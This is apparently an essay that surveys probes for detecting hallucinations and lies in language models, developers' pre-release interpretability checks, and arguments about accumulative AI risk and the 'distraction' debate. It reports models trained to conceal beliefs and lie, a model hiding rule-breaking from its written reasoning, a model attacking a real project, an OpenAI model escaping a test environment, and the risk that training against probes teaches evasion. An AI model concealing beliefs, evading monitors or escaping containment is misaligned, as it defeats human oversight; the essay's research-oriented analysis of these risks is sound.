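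These signals measure familiarity better than they measure truth. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and the recognition mechanism operates on this false belief as it does on true ones. A probe for familiarity might therefore flag a claim about an obscure chemist's birthday but miss a common misconception.

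### How well probes detect hallucinations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results on long answers, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. Their probe reads activations at every token, so it can flag an invented name while the model is still writing.

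AUC measures the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher reading than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe scored 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model scored 0.90. Methods based on how uncertain the model was about its words scored at most 0.71. The better probe did equally well on medical questions, which it hadn't seen in training.

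The better probe caught 72 per cent of the hallucinations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct items. In a long answer with 50 correct names and dates and 5 invented ones, the probe would flag about 5 of the correct ones and 3 or 4 of the invented ones. These warnings would help a reader decide what to check, but more than half of them would be wrong. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may actually be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly marked 16 per cent of the unchanged items.

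Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and having it say it didn't know whenever a reading got too high. Accuracy on the remaining questions improved, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The method is also less suited to statements that make false connections between real things. For example, when Claude presented real candidates for two Wyoming state offices as rivals for the US Senate, there may have been no invented name to flag.

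One result casts doubt on whether these probes mainly detect a model's private knowledge. A probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by another, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from its own model. The probed model has no access to what the writing model knew, so the probe seems to rely on errors that an informed person could also spot in the text. That is adequate for catching misinformation, but less promising for catching a model that lies well about something only it knows.

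Results on new kinds of data vary. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that several more elaborate methods had no clear advantage over simple linear probes. It attributes the failures to generalize to detectors picking up cues specific to one dataset or task.

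Detecting a hallucination doesn't necessarily help to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering with the same signal did not fix them, and *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) describes the same problem with medical answers. These results are not very surprising, because steering can make a model refuse to answer, as Ferrando and colleagues showed, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

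### How well probes detect lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most demanding test of lie detection. They first told 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. Then they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something without being told to in the conversation. One version was trained to treat every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, and then wrote that it had no information about this.

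The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives median scores on the Qwen models.

| Method | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

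When models were instructed to lie, all of these methods worked better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, two of the methods performed close to chance. The only one that still worked well, scoring 0.82, was having another model read the written reasoning. But this method had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning. It would lose that advantage if a model left the belief out of its written reasoning.

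To test whether the training had caused the poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary versions of the models the same secret as an instruction. The "did you lie?" probe's score recovered to 0.85, so training apparently weakened the signal it relied on. The other two methods still did badly, which suggests that they could never detect this kind of lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, help to explain why. They asked models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as the usual assistant and once as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But the instruction to play a character came only before false answers, so a probe could succeed by noticing the instruction. When the researchers placed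 both answers after the same instruction, the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. It was now giving the true answers higher readings for dishonesty than the false ones.

In another test, the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. One answer was "(13)", which is correct but ignores the formatting instruction, and the other was "[11]", which is incorrect but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on Llama, and the exception gave reversed readings on other tests. The probes were apparently tracking whether an answer followed instructions more than whether it was true.

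A probe trained to detect honesty can learn to detect obedience instead, because the honest examples in its training data are often obedient too. Suppose one activation represents truth and another represents obedience. If every honest example is (1, 1) and every lie is (0, 0), a probe can separate them perfectly using either number. But a probe that uses the second number will misclassify both a true but disobedient answer, (1, 0), and a false but obedient one, (0, 1). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about training data in which the true answer is always the instructed one. The activations still contain information about truth, but the probe can fit the examples without using it.

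Von Klinski and colleagues broke the link in the training data by adding examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly. Their new probe reached 0.98 when both answers followed the same instruction, an improvement that came from only a few simple kinds of fact. But they tested single questions, not long conversations or models trained to hide something, and they expect other misleading cues to remain.

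Lies about what a model knows are particularly hard to detect. In one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by four open models, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it does know it. A model that really didn't know might use exactly the same words. On Llama's responses in this part, the benchmark's standard probe scored an AUC of 0.12, meaning that it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 88% of pairs.

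Al Zami and colleagues tried to solve this by looking for a signal of whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places, and put the same scripted denial after each one. Subtracting the average activations for the second group from those for the first gave a vector for denying something the model knows. This vector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. They also compared six detectors across the whole benchmark, allowing each to flag at most 1 per cent of honest answers. None caught even half of the lies on any model.

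### What developers look for before release

Anthropic has used internal signals in its pre-release tests since at least September 2025. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then repeated some of the safety tests. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test should behave worse without that recognition. Anthropic did this again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and also estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

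For Opus 4.6, the company also used a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but can still be wrong.

While Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) was still in training, an automated system sampled its transcripts and flagged those in which features for deception, cheating or distress were in the top 1 per cent of their range, according to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the system card. This rule always flags something, even when nothing is wrong, so the system then grouped the transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. It found cases of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In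 one case, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them (*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary). As with the emotion vectors, this doesn't show that the model felt guilty.

*Section 4a* of the summary reports that when Mythos Preview broke rules, features for concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active even though its written reasoning gave no sign of them. It adds that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but considered the remaining risks more than negligible. The company also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before its staff could use the model in agentic tools. Its overall judgement drew partly on the interpretability evidence, which nobody could have got by reading the transcripts.

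A developer's judgement of a model's risk can still change after release. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for the next version because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which it attributed the change to. This evidence came from the models' behaviour, not their internal states. A developer that relied only on internal checks would have had less reason to revise its rating.

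### What a model believes, and other limits

Researchers have no agreed test of what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress, because nobody can measure a detector's accuracy without examples that are known to be deceptive. They compare some cases of apparent deception to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that its owner opens the door when it whines. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice could likewise be following a habit, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

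Instructions can also change what a model seems to believe. A model playing a flat-earther might be lying, or it might temporarily represent the Earth as flat. The same uncertainty applies to the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing its target as simulated. It often gave bad reasons for that description, but it could still have believed it, in which case there was no lie to detect.

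Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking for the belief in other ways, such as by using the French translations. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, since showing what a model really believes is already a kind of lie detection. Their test therefore leaves out the most worrying case, a model whose concealed belief doesn't show up anywhere researchers know to look.

Rewarding a model for low readings on a deception probe could make it more honest, but it could also teach it to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect. The readings would fall in either case, so they wouldn't show the developer which had happened. Keeping some probes out of training would help, though further training for other purposes can still shift the activations they depend on. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, so their results may be optimistic.

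Researchers also see only part of what happens in a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method for tracing Claude's computations captured only a fraction of them, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent, by comparison, may write thousands of words of reasoning for a single task. Automated tools are faster, but people have to check them too. Failing to detect concealment is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

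Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, but could still be useful alongside other kinds of audit. That seems right for hidden aims, where even an unreliable warning may be better than none. Many mundane harms call for other tools. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour without establishing what it believes. Emotional dependence doesn't require any falsehood. A companion chatbot could remember a lonely user's birthday and ask about her day while she gradually stops seeing her friends. If it never wrote an untrue sentence, probes for lying would not detect the harm.

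## Whether mundane harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

A chatbot that gradually takes the place of a user's friends harms one person, but chatbots could do this to millions of people while false stories spread and companies replace workers with AI agents. Each of these harms would be mundane on its own. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that together they could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control.

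### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. In Bostrom's example, a system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived leads to irreversible collapse.

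A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society at once. In the accumulative case, different AI systems damage different parts, such as banks or the news media, and the damage spreads through the connections between those parts.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect the state to be watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

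The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. AI causes many smaller harms in different parts of society.
2. These harms make one another worse.
3. Together they weaken society faster than it recovers.
4. A shock arrives that is too large for the weakened society to withstand.
5. The collapse that follows is worldwide and permanent.

There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for false information and harm to some vulnerable users. The story shows how the other four premises could be true, but it isn't evidence that they are.

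Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario also relies on more than mundane harms. It includes an attack that cuts off electricity on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, and pathogens that small laboratories have designed with AI. The mundane harms matter because they make recovery harder.

### A toy model of resilience

Suppose that a society's resilience, its ability to withstand a shock, starts at 100 points. Small harms remove 8 points a year, and repairs restore 5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure resilience on such a scale. After ten years the society has

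100 − 10 × (8 − 5) = 70 points

At the start, the society would have survived a shock of 75 with 25 points left. Now that it has lost 30 points, the same shock breaks it. Two years earlier, with 76 points, it would have barely survived. Historians would probably blame the shock, even though the society would have survived it without the earlier losses.

If repairs restored 8 points a year, nothing would accumulate, and the society would still have 100 points after a century of constant harm. The argument therefore turns on recovery. It matters, too, how recovery changes as the damage grows. People may respond more strongly to bigger problems, or a weakened society may get worse at repairing itself:

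| Points restored each year | Resilience after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 per cent of the points lost so far | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 per cent of current resilience | 62 | 1 |

In the second row, the harms never stop, but resilience settles at 80, so a shock of 75 never breaks the society. In the last row, the society repairs itself more slowly as it weakens, so its decline speeds up. Kasirzadeh expects something like the last row, with each new disruption more likely to add to existing problems than to prompt a correction.

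AI could also reduce resilience without doing any obvious harm. A food and water specialist quoted in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that farmers who rely too heavily on one technology become less resilient, because resilience comes from having a variety of crops, techniques and tools. A farm that follows an AI system's advice might have better harvests every year until something happens that the system can't handle, so good results in ordinary years can be misleading. The specialist's warning is one expert's judgement, not a measurement.

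### How harms could make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to do more total damage than they would have done separately. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause one, mainly by damaging society's ability to respond to problems.

Bales describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Dealing with one harm could use up the money and staff needed for another, much as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might have little reason to act. And disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. In the toy model, all four reduce the number of points that society restores each year.

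Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. But the paper deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it studies possible failures before a mission. It makes a good case that a polycrisis is plausible, which is all Bales sets out to do, but gives little idea of how likely one is.

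Bales's polycrisis could end in ways other than collapse. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Or an AI system could seize control of a society too divided to stop it. This last possibility connects the accumulative hypothesis with the decisive one, because a system would need less capability to overpower a weakened society than a healthy one. Even someone who worries only about a sudden takeover therefore has a reason to care about smaller harms.

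### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without a shock or a collapse. People influence governments by voting and companies by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible influence that matters more, because these institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers.

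If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would need people less. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies might come to resemble some oil-rich states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Automated weapons might remove the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would risk losing to competitors that didn't, so everyone would feel pressure to hand more control to AI.

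In the milder version of this future, people are richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what their governments do. In the extreme version, they can't afford necessities, because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

The toy model doesn't fit this argument well, because a society could become better at surviving shocks every year while its people lost all influence over it. Many of the steps wouldn't be harms, either. A patient who gets better advice from an AI doctor benefits, and so does a company that cuts its costs. Gradual disempowerment is therefore not, strictly speaking, a case of mundane harms adding up. Developers who eliminated hallucination and sycophancy could still contribute to it, and might even speed it up, because people would have more reason to trust their systems.

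### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best evidence about individuals comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot can leave people less in charge of their own lives.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which is reality distortion. It might pressure someone who loves the forest into judging that jobs matter more, which is value judgement distortion. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think, which is action distortion.

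One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from none to severe. The ratings mainly measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

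Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once.

These are small percentages of a very large number. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, then

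100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

of them have severe potential for reality distortion. That is a count of conversations, not people, and one very troubled user could account for dozens.

The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

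Different people may have been giving feedback. Suppose 10 of 200 rated conversations involve distortion, and 100 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear and the share of rated conversations involving distortion rises from 5 to 10 per cent, although there is no more distortion than before. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

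Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when the transcript showed that a user had come to believe something false. It was below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a preference model of the sort used in training would correct the problem. They collected 360 prompts that invite Claude to take over the user's judgement and had it write 32 answers to each. Claude took over the user's judgement about as often in the answers the preference model scored highest as in the others. Training on these scores wouldn't fix the problem, though it might not make it much worse.

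### From conversations to a society

Most of these figures describe only the potential for harm, and none of them measures harm to a society. A person who asks whether an ex-partner was cruel, for example, may ignore Claude's answer or hear the same thing from a friend. But the true rate of harm could be higher than the detected rate, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

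The true rate could also be lower, because false alarms matter as much here as they do when probes are used to detect rare lies. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

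The effect on society also depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If a million people each come to believe something false about a different neighbour, many of them will suffer but the courts and the government will carry on as usual, whereas the same false belief about an election would cause a political crisis. The persuasion experiments found that chatbots can change political opinions, but Sharma and colleagues counted how often conversations went wrong without measuring whether they pushed people in a common direction. They also did not subtract the good that other conversations do, such as weakening someone's belief in a conspiracy theory.

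The approval ratings are more useful for the accumulative argument, because they are evidence about recovery. People can't complain about a false belief they don't know they have, so a company that relied on ratings to find problems would miss some of this harm, or even mistake it for success. But companies have other sources of information. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, although early users had liked it.

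Sharma and colleagues also suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. Before AI systems replace workers, workers who use AI will compete with workers who don't. If those who use it are faster, employers will prefer them, even if their work reflects the chatbot's values more than their own. Human values could then lose influence over the economy while people still had jobs. A week of consumer chats can't test this idea. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, so the agreement between them isn't independent support.

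### Do societies adapt?

People often resist when technology makes their lives worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for imagining a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Countries also differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The European Union's worker protections and the Chinese government's control over companies could each lead to a different outcome from that in the United States.

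Jedlička also complains that the two accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. This is a fair criticism of their emphasis, but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They worry that fixing one can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for money while the government no longer depends on them.

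Resistance also requires leverage. A strike works because the employer loses money when people stop working, but the employer would lose little if AI could do their jobs. The objection is therefore strongest in the early stages, while institutions still need people, and it weakens if AI takes over most of the work. Voters would keep some power as long as governments respected elections.

The speed at which harms appear also matters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people took decades to learn to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could produce subtler versions of all of these before people learn to recognise them.

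Some recent evidence suggests that companies and governments are adapting. Newer models endorse delusions less often than GPT-4o did, and some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. But no single company or government can restore trust in the news or replace millions of jobs the way one company can fix its sycophantic chatbot.

Jedlička concedes that the historical record may be too encouraging, since people living today are here because earlier societies survived. Jedlička also expects that AI could provoke serious and perhaps violent conflict. Such conflict might lead to adaptation by forcing companies and governments to change course, but it might also cause an already weakened society to collapse.

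### Would a collapse be permanent?

Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived and rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and gives the example of Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, since Covid reached almost every country and their economies recovered.

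A collapse would be permanent only if something prevented the survivors from ever rebuilding. There might be too few of them, or a regime that took power in the chaos might use AI surveillance to stop every revolt. In the second case, the smaller harms would have helped the regime take power, but the regime's own power would make the loss permanent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a collapse, but it has to explain why people couldn't take back their influence. They argue that any country that tried would fall behind its competitors, and that its people might no longer have the means to force the change. This is plausible, but it's a forecast about institutions that don't exist yet.

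Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version needs only the first four premises. Imagine someone who gives a 10 per cent chance that those four are all true, and a 5 per cent chance that the resulting collapse would then be worldwide and permanent:

Catastrophe: 10%

Existential catastrophe: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

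The figures are invented, but anyone who thinks humanity would probably recover should find the weaker version much more likely. A fifty-year collapse would still be a very good reason to reduce the smaller harms.

### Does every harm become existential?

Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and the paper's account of how small harms could add up to the end of civilisation includes only risks that could affect whole systems. Without that limit, almost any harm might seem to count as an existential risk, even a chatbot's error about a chemist's birthday. The paper does not specify how serious a harm must be to qualify.

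Asking whether the catastrophe would still happen without a particular harm can lead us to overlook harms that together cause it. In the toy model, 800 harms that each lower the society's resilience by 0.01 points a year would account for the entire loss of 8 points a year. Removing any one of them would raise resilience after ten years only from 70 to 70.1, so the shock of 75 would still break the society, and we would wrongly dismiss each of the 800 harms.

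A harm is better judged by how much of the total loss it causes and whether it makes other harms worse or recovery slower. Getting someone's birthday wrong does almost nothing on either count. A false story that persuades half a country to reject an honest election does far more, because it makes other problems harder for the government to solve. Even so, calling the story a possible contributor to an existential catastrophe is clearer than calling it an existential risk.

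The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test, because if a society seems healthy, a believer can always reply that the damage is building up unseen. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find slow harms harder to notice than a single disaster, but it offers its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence. In response to critics who find the hypothesis too complex to be useful, Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that could give early warning.

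Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of national income that goes to workers, which they put at around 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century. They also suggest tracking the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make and the proportion of popular entertainment that people still create. A steady fall in the human share of all three would support their argument, and stable figures over many years of rapid AI adoption would count against it. But no one could tell from the figures when people had lost the ability to reverse the trend.

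## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If small harms can contribute to a catastrophe, people who fear extinction have a good reason to help users whom chatbots mislead or isolate. But many critics argue that warnings about extinction take attention, money and political effort away from people AI is already hurting. This distraction argument is a causal claim, so evidence can support or undermine it.

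### The critics' case

*Nature* published the best-known version of the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial complained that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

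Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender describe the neglected harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These harms include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Hanna and Bender also compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison no longer fits agents that can complete long programming tasks, but the harms they list are real regardless of how capable the models are.

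Timnit Gebru, who founded Hanna's institute, applies the argument to research as well as regulation. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) blamed effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk, for driving the research agenda in AI. In a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

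In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) believes that many people who predict extinction mean it, but worries that their predictions still hide AI's real problems and work as advertising. Ball also thinks the predictions shift blame away from companies. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". But the usual safeguards were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, so the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can be careless with a model that also does things nobody intended. Still, a reader who hears only about the rogue model may not ask what the company did wrong.

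Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, takes a milder position in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He says we should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but fears that if everyone panics about it, nobody will discuss anything else, such as how employers could use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously but think extreme hopes and fears get in the way of governing AI well.

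### What "distraction" takes for granted

Whether people consider time spent on extinction wasted depends on how likely they think extinction is. Evidence about where attention goes can't settle that disagreement. It bears more directly on the criticism from Mollick, who accepts the danger but argues that it gets too large a share of the attention.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses *Nature* of ignoring a basic rule of risk management, which is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price takes commercial aviation as a comparison. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 per cent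 chance of extinction or something similar. Even if that were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 500 times Price's limit:

0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005

0.00005 / 0.0000001 = 500

Ball answers that such probabilities seem to have no basis. Price replies that people who manage new risks always have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100.

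Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that this risk gets the right amount of attention now. Price would rather people studied present and future risks together, since regulators have to deal with both and decisions made today can limit later choices.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises:

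1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI when they propose laws.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

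Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, because it both attracted investors and made people more worried about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Talk of extinction could still have contributed to the growth, and even a small effect could matter when so much money is involved, but nobody has measured that effect.

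Executives have also been prominent in the debate about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that powerful industries have long dominated discussions of policy, and that tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down risks. They think warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation. Gebru could reply that this depends on the regulation, since an executive might welcome a law about hypothetical future systems because it would leave today's products alone.

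Some critics also doubt that the executives believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that executives who think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. An executive could answer that the danger is some years away, or that competitors would carry on regardless. That answer may be sincere, but it is also convenient for the executive.

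Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They note that when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a public scandal, and may still prefer to talk about the distant future when it has a choice. Swoboda and colleagues also mention whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which they take to mean that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. The allegations would also fit a company that was happy to discuss extinction in general terms but not the problems with its own products.

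Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians still address present harms. They cite an executive order by President Biden that covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's record in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. The critics' best example of distraction is the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, as climate summits focus on warming instead of local air pollution.

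They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. But they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, a developer that removes biased and toxic text from its training data may reduce present harms without doing much to prevent a loss of control.

Their objections show that the critics have not proved their case, but most of the evidence on both sides consists of individual examples, so distraction may still be happening.

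### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the argument. They involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

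Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people, the group that read about it should have given present harms lower ratings than the group that read nothing. The table shows the differences between these two groups.

| Rating | Experiment | Difference |
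|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 |
| | June | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 |
| | June | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 |
| | June | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 |
| | June | +0.11 |

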